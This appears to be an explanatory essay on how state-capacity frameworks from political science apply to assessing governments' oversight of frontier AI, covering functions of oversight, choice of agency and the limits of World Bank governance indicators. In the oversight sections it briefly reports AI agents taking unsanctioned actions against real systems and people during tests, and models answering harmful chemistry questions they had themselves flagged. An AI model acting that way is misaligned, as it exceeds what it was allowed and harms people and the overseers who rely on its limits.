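# Assessing a government's capacity to oversee frontier AI with state-capacity frameworks from political science

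## What political scientists mean by state capacity

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its own decisions. When a parliament votes for an income tax, a vaccination campaign or a pesticide ban, state capacity enables officials to collect the money, reach the children and find the farms that still use the pesticide. Political scientists disagree about much beyond this core idea, but *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, a 2021 article by Hanson and Sigman that builds a statistical index of state capacity, finds that many works share it. Broadstreet's *State capacity*, an essay on a blog about historical political economy, defines the term more plainly as the link between what political leaders intend and what actually happens.

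State capacity is distinct from willingness to act. A low tax take may mean that the tax office is weak, or only that voters prefer low taxes. Capacity is also distinct from size. Hanson and Sigman borrow political scientist Francis Fukuyama's distinction between a state's scope, meaning how much it tries to do, and its strength in doing it. Fukuyama's example is the United States, which attempts less than many rich countries but has great power to make and enforce laws within the scope it has chosen. Capacity also doesn't depend on whether a state's aims are good, so an efficient secret police counts as evidence of it.

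### Where the idea came from

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) supplied two of the foundations, a definition of the state and a model of bureaucracy. He defined the state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory (reproduced in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*). Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe the core of his bureaucratic model as a disciplined hierarchy of professional public servants who win their posts on merit, follow rules and treat cases impersonally. Weber meant this as an "ideal type", a deliberately pure model against which to compare real administrations. The model matters for state capacity because officials of this kind outlast the rulers they serve, so a decision can remain in force after the person who made it has left.

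The dominant theories in American political science in the 1950s and 1960s treated government as an arena in which interest groups competed, and largely left out the bureaucracy that carried out the resulting policies. *The State of State Capacity* (Cingolani 2013), a literature review, traces the modern concept to a reaction against that view in the late 1970s and 1980s.

Part of the reaction was historical. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that the states of Western Europe acquired their abilities through war. Rulers needed money for armies, and they could get it only by building an apparatus that drew resources from the population and overcame its resistance. The apparatus then made further wars possible. Tilly summarized the argument in his best-known sentence: "War made the state, and the state made war." In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) even called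 both activities protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy.

Tilly's argument applies less widely than its fame suggests. Cingolani describes Miguel Centeno's work on Latin America, where wars between states were rare and limited, elites were divided, and fighting usually left debt and disorder. Centeno concluded that Europe might be the exception. But Tilly's account still influences the field, which very often measures a state's capacity by the taxes it collects.

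*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out political decisions throughout the territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who could have anyone at hand beheaded but whose subjects were fairly safe once out of her sight. A modern tax office has little despotic power but considerable infrastructural power, because it can assess and tax incomes at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

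Despotic and infrastructural power vary independently, so they yield four types of state. Feudal states had little of either. Imperial states such as Rome had despotic power but little infrastructural power, while the Soviet Union came close to having both. Capitalist democracies are, in Mann's phrase, "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". Most authors now use "state capacity" in a sense that derives from infrastructural power. Hanson and Sigman deliberately exclude despotic power because, they argue, it belongs to the study of political regimes.

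Mann cautioned that democracies with great infrastructural power are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but, by the standard of most historical states, feeble in relation to dominant groups. He also pointed out that the techniques behind infrastructural power, such as literacy, standard measures and rapid communication, spread through society and benefit private organisations too. A state can therefore become steadily more capable while the companies it regulates improve at least as fast.

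A year later, in *Bringing the State Back In*, the collection that gave the revival its slogan, Theda Skocpol wrote of state "capacities" in the plural. She meant the ability of states to implement official goals, especially against the opposition of powerful social groups. Control of the territory, loyal and skilled officials, and plentiful money support state capacity in general, but a state that has all three can still succeed in one field and fail in another. Skocpol quotes the political scientist Stephen Krasner's observation that a state may be unable to change its medical system and yet build an efficient transport network.

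Skocpol's earlier work with Kenneth Finegold, which Cingolani summarises, compares two large recovery programmes that the United States government launched in the 1930s, one for industry and one for agriculture. The industrial programme soon collapsed in conflict and confusion. The agricultural one lasted because it had capable administrators and a unified organisation that learned from experience. A single national score could not have captured this difference. Skocpol advised building any overall judgement from studies of particular sectors.

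She also held that what a state can achieve against a powerful company depends on its resources relative to the company's. Her example was Alfred Stepan's study of Peru, whose military rulers tried to change the pattern of foreign investment in sugar, oil and manufacturing, with mixed success. For each industry, Stepan examined the government's technical skill, its ability to monitor, the investment funds it controlled, and what Peru and the foreign companies each stood to gain from further investment. Of the early work on state capacity, Stepan's study comes closest to the problem of overseeing a few large firms.

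### Four dimensions, and why other authors count more

Most authors divide state capacity into dimensions, or kinds of ability that a state can have in different amounts. Four of these dimensions are directly relevant to supervising an industry.

Fiscal capacity, which some authors call extractive capacity, is the ability to raise revenue. Income tax is the standard example. For a single agency, the term also covers obtaining and spending the money its task requires. Skocpol thought a state's means of raising and deploying money reveal more about its capacities than any other single factor.

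Legal capacity is the ability to make binding rules and enforce them through agencies and courts. For example, a state with legal capacity can make a debtor pay after a creditor wins a judgment. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson use the term more narrowly in their model of how states develop, to mean the ability to enforce contracts and property rights.

Administrative capacity is the skill, organisation and continuity of the officials who carry out policy. A merit civil service, for example, recruits people for their qualifications and keeps them when the government changes.

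Informational capacity is the ability to collect, check and use information about what the state governs. A census is the classic tool, since a ministry cannot plan a district's schools without knowing how many seven-year-olds live there. Historians and political scientists often discuss this capacity in terms of legibility, the degree to which officials can observe a society.

In practice the four abilities depend on one another. To collect an income tax, a state must find out who earns what, employ inspectors who do not steal the proceeds, and be able to take defaulters to court. It needs all of this to raise the revenue that pays the inspectors. Hanson and Sigman give a similar list of what taxation requires, and these requirements explain why many researchers use tax revenue as a proxy for state capacity as a whole. The proxy works for ranking countries but is much less useful for diagnosis,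 because one cannot tell from a revenue shortfall which ability is missing.

Many authors add coercive capacity, the ability to compel obedience, ultimately by force. Weber's definition of the state already includes it, and a government that has lost a province to an insurgency cannot tax it, count its people or enforce judgments there. Cingolani notes that interest in this dimension faded after the classic histories of state formation and returned in the early 2000s, after several states had collapsed. Coercive capacity distinguishes Somalia from Switzerland far better than it distinguishes Switzerland from Denmark. Most of the analysis can give it little attention, because the governments that oversee the leading Western AI companies firmly control their territory, and their regulators would use force only after a long series of letters, fines and court orders.

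Cingolani found at least seven dimensions of state capacity in use. Four are coercive, fiscal, administrative and legal capacity. Transformative capacity is the power to reshape an economy, as South Korea did by building up its information technology industry. Relational capacity is how far the state reaches into society and across its territory, and is similar to Mann's infrastructural power. Political capacity is elected leaders' leverage over parties and legislatures. Cingolani considers it less closely linked to the core concept than the others.

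Informational capacity is not listed separately among the seven. Hanson and Sigman put data collection and record keeping under administrative capacity, while other researchers have built separate measures of information. The case for separating informational from administrative capacity is strong for a technical industry, because an agency may have excellent staff in a well-run office and still lack access to what they need to examine.

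Cingolani explains that the lists differ so much partly because many studies don't ask what the state needs capacity for. Scholars of civil war look at armies, while scholars of industrialisation look at planning ministries. Development economists have tended to focus on property rights, and political scientists on internal order. Ideology also matters. A reader who wants the state to steer industry will count transformative capacity as a strength, but one who fears intervention may not count it at all.

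Some of the disagreement is over what capacity means. Most of the literature treats it as power to act, but the tradition behind legal capacity prizes institutions that limit power, such as independent courts and checks on the executive. Cingolani describes this as a confusion between the capacity to do and the capacity to refrain from doing. A court can both support and limit a regulator's power, since it can enforce a fine or annul it. Adding the dimensions into a single total can mislead because it treats them all as the same good.

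### Frontier AI and the bodies that oversee it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year. A model is the trained program that produces the answers, and "general-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise contracts and discuss chemistry. Frontier developers are the few companies that train such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

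Much of what governments know about these models comes from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and an overseer needs to know both. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are similar to standardised exams. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. The company Scale AI developed it with the American government to measure how much a model helps its user and where the model's safeguards fall short. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and the best reached about 67% accuracy. Even when a model flagged a question as open to harmful use, it usually went on to answer.

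Oversight means learning what frontier developers do, judging the risk, deciding on a response and enforcing it, so testing is only part of it. At the end of 2026, four public bodies are central to oversight in the United States and Europe.

- The American body, CAISSI, which began as the AI Safety Institute, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for risks to national security, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, its parent agency).
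- The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, also tests frontier models, and has worked jointly with its American counterpart.
- The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, receives the reports of serious safety incidents that state law requires from frontier developers.

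Weber, Tilly, Mann and Skocpol wrote about states that tax, police and develop a territory with millions of inhabitants, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier AI models. What can ideas developed to explain such states contribute to the supervision of so few companies?

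## Deciding what is being assessed: which body, which task, and ability or will

Before state-capacity research can help, an assessor has to decide what oversight consists of, whose capacity to assess, and whether to count powers that a government has but doesn't use. These decisions can change the rating completely. In 2026 the American federal government looks very capable when judged by its power to make and enforce law, but much less so when judged by the small office that tests AI models for it.

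### Breaking oversight into functions

Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin's book *The Government of Risk* (2001) divides the control of a risk into standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification, as *Brief book review* (2019) explains. For a speed limit, these are the number on the sign, the camera and the fine. Overseeing frontier AI requires a finer division, into five functions, because receiving a developer's report and judging whether it is correct take different staff, and the standards go out of date so fast that keeping them current is a separate job.

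Finding out means learning which models a developer is training and using, and what has gone wrong with them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a licensing-style regime in which companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical security and cybersecurity, report large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and share the results of safety tests. The readiness framework in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes channels for reporting incidents and near misses, because much of what an overseer needs to know emerges only after release.

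Evaluating means working out whether the information is true and how much risk it implies. This task should be assessed separately because, as *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) explains, a company can disclose everything the law requires and still leave the regulator unable to understand or verify it. For example, an agency might receive every safety report on time but employ nobody who could repeat any of the tests.

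Deciding means choosing a response, often before the evidence is complete. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public institutions make some of these choices in advance through "if-then" triggers, so that a given capability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to an independent review, tighter access or a suspension.

Compelling means getting a developer to comply with a decision it dislikes.

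Revising the rules is the function that assessors most easily forget. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that in the same month OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its performance to computation it did while answering. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. A government with that rule would have needed officials able to notice the problem and change or replace the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the rules to companies, selected for example by their annual spending on AI research, which would leave less to revise. Xavier would review the arrangements every three or six months,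 whichever trigger is used.

A government body can perform one function well and have no role in another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the United Kingdom and the European Union. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The UK AI Security Institute runs some of the most demanding tests anywhere, but companies choose whether to submit their models, and the institute cannot make them change those models. Praise for its evaluations is therefore not evidence that the UK can compel a developer to do anything.

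How much of each function a government needs depends on its regulatory regime. A disclosure regime requires developers to report or publish specified information. An approval regime requires them to get an authority's consent before releasing a model. A liability regime lets them release a model without that consent but makes them pay for harm that their carelessness causes.

| Function | Disclosure | Approval before release | Liability |
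|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | Receive developers' reports | Get access to the model before the public does | Reconstruct events after a harm |
| Evaluate | Spot false or incomplete reports | Test each model in the time available | Prove carelessness and causation in court |
| Decide | Warn, investigate or do nothing | Approve, refuse or set conditions | Sue or settle |
| Compel | Penalise missing or false reports | Stop a release | Collect damages |
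| Revise the rules | Update the list of what to report | Update tests and thresholds | Leave much of the work to courts |

Real laws mix these regimes. SB 1047 would have required safety plans from developers and let the state's attorney general seek damages when a failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. California would have needed officials who could read the plans and lawyers who could win the case, but not a laboratory that could approve models before launch. Approval is the most demanding regime because the government has to finish its evaluation while a company with a commercial deadline waits. The 2025 licensing proposal would encourage participation by making it a condition of access to the newest AI chips. A state would then need control over the chip supply more than fast courts.

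How much weight each function deserves depends partly on a judgement about the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in July 2025 that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the dangers, which would put finding out and evaluating first. A year later, Schwab and colleagues report, the UK institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events. Learning still matters, but these incidents make it harder to justify leaving the power to compel for later.

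### Choosing the unit

Most measures of state capacity describe whole countries. Research on the differences between agencies of the same state gives strong reasons not to apply a country's score to its AI regulator.

The most detailed study, Bersch, Praça and Taylor's *State Capacity, Bureaucratic Politicization, and Corruption in the Brazilian State* (2017), used the records of more than 326,000 federal civil servants to compare Brazilian agencies. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, they explain that they measured the capacity of the 95 most important agencies by the share of staff in expert careers, how long careers lasted, how many staff were on loan from elsewhere, and average pay. They measured autonomy, roughly an agency's independence from political parties, separately. Although the agencies belonged to the same state and shared a constitution and treasury,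 their results differed widely. The central bank, the foreign ministry and the securities commission did well on both measures, while the ministries of cities and of sport, which presidents often used to reward coalition partners with jobs, did badly on both.

Bersch and colleagues then checked the scores against ten years of press reports of corruption. An increase in capacity from the level of a weak educational research foundation to that of the comptroller general's office, which fights corruption, was associated with half as many reports. Corruption was a sensible test because every agency can suffer from it. But an honest agency may still be bad at its job, and journalists watch some agencies more closely than others. The study is stronger evidence for measuring agencies one by one than for any particular forecast of how well they will regulate.

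Agencies within one government can differ as much as rich and poor countries do. Hickey and Pruce, in *How politics and power shape state capacity*, cite the sociologist Erin McDonnell's comparison of corruption scores, in which Ghana's best- and worst-rated agencies are about as far apart as Belgium and Mozambique. In *Patchwork Leviathan*, McDonnell (2020) explains such "pockets" of effectiveness by the concentration of scarce resources. A few skilled officials can transform an office if they work there together, but they achieve little when scattered across many. Hickey and Pruce, who draw on studies of finance ministries, central banks and revenue authorities in five African countries, put more emphasis on politics, arguing that effective agencies tend to emerge when rulers give politically astute managers the room to build them.

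This research is mostly about strong agencies in weak states, but both explanations can also account for weak agencies in strong states. A rich state has plenty of accountants, judges and tax inspectors, but none of them can design a test for whether a model will deceive its operators. The people who can are scarce even in rich countries, so McDonnell's point about scattering applies there too. A capable state also may not give a new agency the political backing that its central bank enjoys. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI, the American evaluator, as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. A high national score would not have shown any of these problems, though the last is weak evidence about skill, since an office can stop publishing and still do good work in private.

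Hanson and Sigman object to dividing the state into ever smaller functions because, they argue, differences in capacity then start to reflect what politicians chose to prioritise. They instead define state capacity by the core functions of defending against external threats, keeping internal order, providing basic economic infrastructure and raising revenue. Their approach suits comparisons of whole states over decades, but none of those functions resembles testing an AI model, and they describe measurement below the national level as complementary to their own. An assessor of AI oversight can accept their warning and still study agencies, as long as the assessor records political priorities as a separate finding.

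The right unit to assess is usually the smallest set of bodies that together carry out all the functions of the regime. At the federal level, that set includes more than CAISSI, which can test a model but not order changes to it. A US state can also be the unit. California has its own legislature, taxes, courts and attorney general, and an office that receives developers' incident reports, but federal law can override its rules and it has no intelligence service. State laws can also conflict with each other. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that two states could adopt the same computing threshold but count the computation differently, and so cover different models.

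State-capacity frameworks fit the European Union worst, because it is not a state. It has no army and depends on its member states for most of its budget, so it would appear barely functional on a measure based on tax revenue or the monopoly of force. Yet its AI Office has legal powers over frontier developers that no member state's evaluation body can match. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, address this by including the EU as a "supranational comparator" beside seven countries and noting that the AI Office, the Commission and national institutions enforce its AI Act together. An assessor can begin with the AI Office for frontier models, but national authorities matter much more for a hospital's diagnostic tool built on such a model.

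### Ability, scope and will

In *The Missing Dimension of Stateness*, Fukuyama (2004) distinguishes a state's scope, meaning how much it attempts, from its strength, meaning its capacity to carry that out, and complains that people often say "strength" when they mean scope. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Britain has given its AI Security Institute a narrow scope, and a critic who calls the institute weak because it never fines anyone is complaining about its scope. Legislation can also make a state look stronger than it is. According to Schwab and colleagues, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. Passing those bills would immediately widen both states' scope but would not by itself add an inspector or a laboratory. Fukuyama thought that ambitious scope with limited capacity produced the worst economic results of any combination,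 but he was writing about growth in developing countries, so this is at most a caution for regulators.

Ability is also easy to confuse with will. Hanson and Sigman warn that judging capacity by a state's effects on society risks mistaking a decision not to use power for an inability to use it. An absence of fines, for instance, could mean that enforcement is weak, that companies are complying, or that a minister favours them. They prefer to measure the resources and organisational competence inside the state, which exist whether or not politicians use them. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, also rejects measures of output and proposes rating an executive by its capacity and autonomy.

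The advice is sound for a whole state but works less well for a single agency. A country's tax system stays in place when the legislature's priorities change, but a small evaluator's staff and budget result from recent political decisions and can be lost with the next one. If the government is unwilling to staff and fund the agency, the agency becomes unable to do its work.

Some scholars therefore treat political support as part of capacity. The best-known version is the framework of Wu, Ramesh and Howlett (2015), who define policy capacity as the skills and resources needed to perform policy functions. They distinguish analytical skills, which produce sound knowledge of a problem; operational skills, which turn resources into action; and political skills, which win and keep support. Each kind exists at the level of the individual, the organisation and the wider system, giving nine types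 of capacity. In AI oversight, an engineer's ability to design a good test would be analytical capacity at the individual level. A regulator that can hire that engineer before a company does has operational capacity at the organisational level. Public trust in the regulator would be political capacity at the system level.

Gen and Wright (2015), in *Policy capacity is necessary but not sufficient*, agree that politics can decide the outcome but don't count it as part of policy capacity. Writing about health reform, they treat policy capacity as a set of technical abilities that reformers must supplement with public engagement and advocacy. Much of the disagreement is over whether to count political support as part of capacity, since hardly anyone in this debate thinks an agency can do without it.

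The difference between ability and will matters when a government could pay for a strong evaluator but does not, and the United States in 2026 comes close to this case. In July, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a large new commitment to AI, although overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027. A Senate draft budget would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology and is in the same department as CAISSI (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Some legislators do want to strengthen CAISSI's position. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the office into law and authorise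 funding. The bill is still at an early stage, and authorising funding would not by itself provide the money.

Hanson and Sigman's approach implies that the United States has ample capacity and has chosen to have a small evaluator. The policy-capacity view implies that a political system that cannot sustain support for the evaluator lacks part of the capacity to oversee AI, even if the government is rich. The first reading identifies the cause more accurately, and it keeps an assessor from recommending tax reform or better training when the obstacle is a legislative vote. The second better predicts what oversight will happen next year.

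The narrow reading also has a weakness in an emergency, because it suggests that a willing government could put things right. Money cannot immediately buy secure facilities, a team that has worked together, or experience with several generations of models, so enough years of neglect turn a lack of will into a lack of ability. Fukuyama's 2004 chapter found that in poor countries, demand for better institutions usually comes from a crisis and lasts only briefly. If rich countries behave similarly over AI, that demand could fade before a new evaluator was ready.

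Assessors can separate ability from will by asking how long the body would need to perform a function if the government fully backed it from today. The obstacle is will if the answer is a few weeks, and ability if it is two years, even if past unwillingness caused the lack of ability. Political support still needs its own entry in the assessment, with evidence such as votes, budgets and vacant posts.

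### A checklist before measuring

- Name the regime, and mark which of the five functions it depends on most.
- List the bodies that perform each function, including courts and export-control offices, and note any function that nobody performs.
- Choose the smallest set of bodies that covers the regime, and say whether it is an agency, a US state, a country or the EU.
- Write down the scope the law gives those bodies before judging how strong they are within it.
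- Estimate how long each missing ability would take to build with full political backing.
- Record political support separately, with a date, because it can change in a week.

The most common mistake in deciding what to assess is using a country-level score to answer an agency-level question, as when someone infers from the United States' high rank for government effectiveness that CAISI can evaluate a new model. Another is treating a law's text as proof of ability. Prabhakar and colleagues say that their framework rates what policies provide on paper and does not estimate enforcement success, so a high score on it cannot show that an agency can enforce them. If a capacity rating jumps when a new minister takes office, before anyone has joined or left the agency, it probably reflects will rather than ability.

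## Checking whether existing indices can be used

Several organisations publish free national scores for nearly every country. These scores may describe the courts that hear an agency's cases, the treasury that funds it and the civil service from which it recruits, but they cannot show whether that agency can evaluate a new model. A score is useful here only if it distinguishes governments by how well they can perform the five functions of oversight.

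### Regulatory Quality and the interests of business

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, first published in 1999, rate more than 200 economies on corruption, the rule of law, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality and how far citizens can hold their rulers to account. According to *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), Bank staff collect no new data but combine 35 existing sources, all of which record perceptions. Of these, 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert assessments.

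The name of the World Bank's Regulatory Quality indicator is misleading for anyone assessing a regulator. *Regulatory Quality (RQ)*, the Bank's 2025 list of the indicator's components, defines it as perceptions of a government's ability to make and carry out policies and regulations that "promote private sector development". The earlier definition, still on Trading Economics' data page *United States*, referred to "sound" policies that "permit and promote" this development. The Bank has dropped "sound", the one word that might have covered protecting the public.

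The components range from the Economist Intelligence Unit's ratings of price controls and red tape to the Heritage Foundation's scores for investment freedom. The table below shows how closer oversight of AI developers might change the scores on six of them.

| What respondents or experts rate | Possible effect of closer AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Time that managers spend dealing with government regulations | Worse, if companies must file incident reports |
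| Policy instability | Worse, if officials often revise technical thresholds |
| How efficiently companies can challenge regulations | Worse, if developers find orders hard to overturn |
| Freedom of foreign investors to take control of domestic companies | Worse, if the state blocks the sale of a developer on security grounds |
| How well competition law prevents unfair competition | Better, if regulators restrain dominant developers |
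| Regulatory enforcement | Better, if the regulator applies its rules consistently |

Strict AI rules could therefore lower a country's score while improving its oversight. Suppose one of two equally competent governments starts to require notice of large training runs, access for its testers and incident reports. Managers there would face more regulation, and the score would fall if enough respondents noticed. The fall would probably be very small, because frontier developers are a tiny share of the businesses the surveys cover, and other companies might welcome a clear and well-enforced rule. AI rules that bind every hospital or bank using a model would affect many more respondents.

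The index's omissions are a bigger problem than its unfavorable questions. No component covers a regulator's technical expertise or its access to companies' systems, so a government could build both from nothing without changing its score.

### From survey answers to a score between 0 and 100

Bank staff first put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. If a survey uses a scale from 1 to 4, a score of 2 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.33. They then average the answers to all the relevant questions from each source, so a survey gains no extra weight by asking more questions.

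These averages still aren't comparable, since one organisation may give almost every country between 6 and 10 out of 10 while another uses the whole scale. Jiang and colleagues handle this with an "unobserved components model", which treats each source as a noisy signal of something that nobody can observe directly:

y(c,k,t) = α(k) + β(k) × [g(c,t) + ε(c,k,t)]

Here y(c,k,t) is the score that source k gives country c in year t, and g(c,t) is the country's true regulatory quality in that year. The error term ε(c,k,t) covers both mistakes and the fact that a source may measure only part of the concept. The constants α(k) and β(k) adjust for how generously source k scores countries and how widely it spreads its scores.

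Apart from an adjustment for changes in the world average, the estimate of g is a weighted average of the adjusted scores. The weight of source k is

w(k) = [1/σ²(k)] / [1 + Σ 1/σ²]

where σ²(k) is the variance of the source's errors and the sum runs over all the sources available for that country. Precise sources count for more. But nobody can check a source against the truth, so the model has to infer precision from agreement. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that sources which correlate more strongly with each other receive more weight. This has an awkward consequence for AI. If someone added a good survey of technical regulators, and its results differed from those of the business surveys, the model would treat it as imprecise and give it little influence.

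Each estimate has a 90% margin of error, equal to 1.64 standard deviations on either side. More sources make the margin narrower. According to the World Bank, a country with one source has about twice the margin of a country with five, and a typical country has about nine sources. If all the sources were equally precise, those figures would imply a standard deviation of about 0.19 for the typical country, and so a margin of roughly 0.3 either way on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5.

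Since December 2025 the Bank has also published scores from 0 to 100. A score of 0 represents an imaginary country with the worst possible rating from every globally representative source, and 100 represents one with the best possible ratings. The Bank converts countries' estimates to this scale linearly. For example, the United Arab Emirates' estimate of 1.13 for 2024 converts to 72.62, according to a note on the new data by the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais. Even a score of 100 would be little evidence that a government can oversee AI, because the sources don't cover AI oversight.

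For the main Western countries in AI, the estimates are too close to rank. Trading Economics gives the United States 1.39 for 2023, and HistorySaid's *United States* lists 1.54 for the United Kingdom and 1.46 for Germany. The World Bank advises that a difference is not significant if the margins of error overlap, and margins of about 0.3 would overlap for all three countries. So the indicator cannot show which of them regulates best, even by its own business-friendly standard.

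Of the four, only China had an estimate below zero, the world average. Yet since 2023 China has required certain generative AI services to pass a security assessment before they reach the public. Low marks for price controls or the treatment of foreign investors are not evidence of how well Chinese officials carry out those assessments.

These 2023 figures all come from the original method, which *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) sets out for 214 economies, and they cannot be compared with newer ones. Singapore scored 2.31 for 2023 under the old method and 2.13 for 2024 under the new one, but the apparent decline may reflect only the revision. The risk of mistaking the revision for a real change is particularly high for Regulatory Quality. Jiang and colleagues found that the new formula caused most of the difference between its old and new estimates, whereas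 the choice of sources and questions mattered more for the other five indicators. Anyone measuring a trend should take every year's figure from the recalculated series, which the World Bank publishes in *Regulatory Quality* (2025).

Even a consistent series changes slowly. Jiang and colleagues report that between 2004 and 2024, only about 7% of national scores across the six indicators improved by a statistically significant amount, and about 6% declined. The Bank also reuses old survey results until the next round, which for some surveys takes about three years. The UK AI Security Institute dates from 2023, so its success or failure could not have shown up in the scores yet, even if the surveys had asked about it.

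The Bank's researchers tested whether their technical choices drive the results. Leaving out any one of the 35 sources produces scores that correlate with the published ones at 0.96 or more, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Giving all sources equal weight makes just as little difference. These results suggest that the scores depend little on how the sources are combined, but the tests cannot detect a topic that all 35 sources omit.

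### The dispute over perceptions

Critics have disputed the World Bank's approach for about two decades. In *Growth and Governance* (2007), Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank objected that respondents' ratings of a government's competence partly reflect their opinion of its policies. A manager who dislikes labour laws may describe the office that enforces them as inefficient, even though it is doing what the legislature wanted. Kurtz and Schrank also suspected a halo effect, in which respondents think well of the administration because the economy has been growing. In *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (2010), Melissa Thomas made the more basic criticism that the Bank had never shown that its indicators measure the concepts they are named after.

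Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, who produced the indicators at the time, replied to Kurtz and Schrank that business surveys and other kinds of sources give countries similar ratings. Such agreement would be surprising if managers' dislike of regulation drove the results. They also found little sign of a halo effect. They have argued that every measure of governance is imprecise, including those built from laws or official statistics, and that theirs at least have published margins of error.

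The reply works against a bias that only managers have, but it is weaker against one they share with experts. Hanson and Sigman, in *The State Capacity Dataset*, warn that knowing a country's growth rate can also influence an expert's view of its bureaucracy, and Jiang and colleagues accept that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions. Much of this dispute is irrelevant to AI oversight, however, because Regulatory Quality is defined as a measure of how well rules promote private business, and it would still measure that if every respondent were unbiased.

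Another problem is that existing indices can largely reflect national wealth. The National Capability Benchmark, a small private project that compares 125 countries, stopped using the World Bank's indicators in August 2026, according to its page *United States*. The four indicators it had used correlated with each other at between 0.93 and 0.98, and with the logarithm of income per person at 0.91. The project's maintainers concluded that they had been counting a single perception of national wealth several times.

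The indicators' correlation with income does not prove they are wrong, because rich countries may really be better governed. But it does mean that high scores for both Government Effectiveness and Regulatory Quality are hardly two separate pieces of evidence. The 2025 revision of the Worldwide Governance Indicators adds to the overlap, since a survey question can now count towards two indicators.

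### One number for the whole state

A measure designed for state capacity ought to do better than one designed around business conditions. The index by Hanson and Sigman combines 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, among them tax revenue as a share of the economy, expert ratings of the bureaucracy, the size of the army and the frequency of censuses. Their model, like the World Bank's, treats the indicators as imperfect signs of something hidden:

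x(k,i,t) = c(k) + Σ λ(k,j) × y(j,i,t) + ε(k,i)

- x(k,i,t) is the observed value of indicator k, such as tax revenue, in country i and year t.
- y(j,i,t) is the country's hidden level of capacity on dimension j in that year. (In the World Bank's equation, y is the observed score.)
- J is the number of dimensions, which the researchers choose in advance. The sum runs from j = 1 to J.
- λ(k,j), the loading, is the strength of the link between dimension j and indicator k.
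- c(k) is the baseline value of the indicator, and ε(k,i) is the error.

Suppose that J is 3 and the dimensions turn out to be extractive, administrative and coercive capacity, as the authors expected. Tax revenue might then have a large loading on extractive capacity, a moderate one on administrative capacity and one near zero on coercive capacity. Every country would get three scores a year, and an assessor could look for the lowest.

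Hanson and Sigman tried models with one, two and three dimensions. They estimated each by Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a computer explores the possible values along several separate random paths, called chains. When the data contain enough information to settle the answer, the chains all converge on the same range of values. Only the one-dimensional model converged consistently, so the published dataset has a single number, Capacity, for each country and year, or 8,254 estimates in all.

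Given this result, assessors of AI oversight cannot use the dataset in the way they would most want to. They cannot tell from one number per country whether a state's weakness is fiscal, administrative or coercive, let alone which improvement would most help its AI regulator.

More than one dimension may exist even though the analysis did not find three. Hanson and Sigman regard the three as distinct in concept but mutually supporting in practice. Countries with good tax offices also tend to have good statistics and good ministries, which makes the dimensions hard to separate statistically. But a single agency can easily be strong in one ability and weak in another, as the UK AI Security Institute is.

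Capacity has passed some inventive tests as a general measure of states. In one, Hanson and Sigman compared it with the results of an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the postal service would return them. About 60% came back. A country one point higher on Capacity, which ranges from −2.31 to 2.96, returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters than another country with the same income. This is good evidence that Capacity reflects how well a state handles routine administration, but evaluating a model that nobody has seen before is far from routine.

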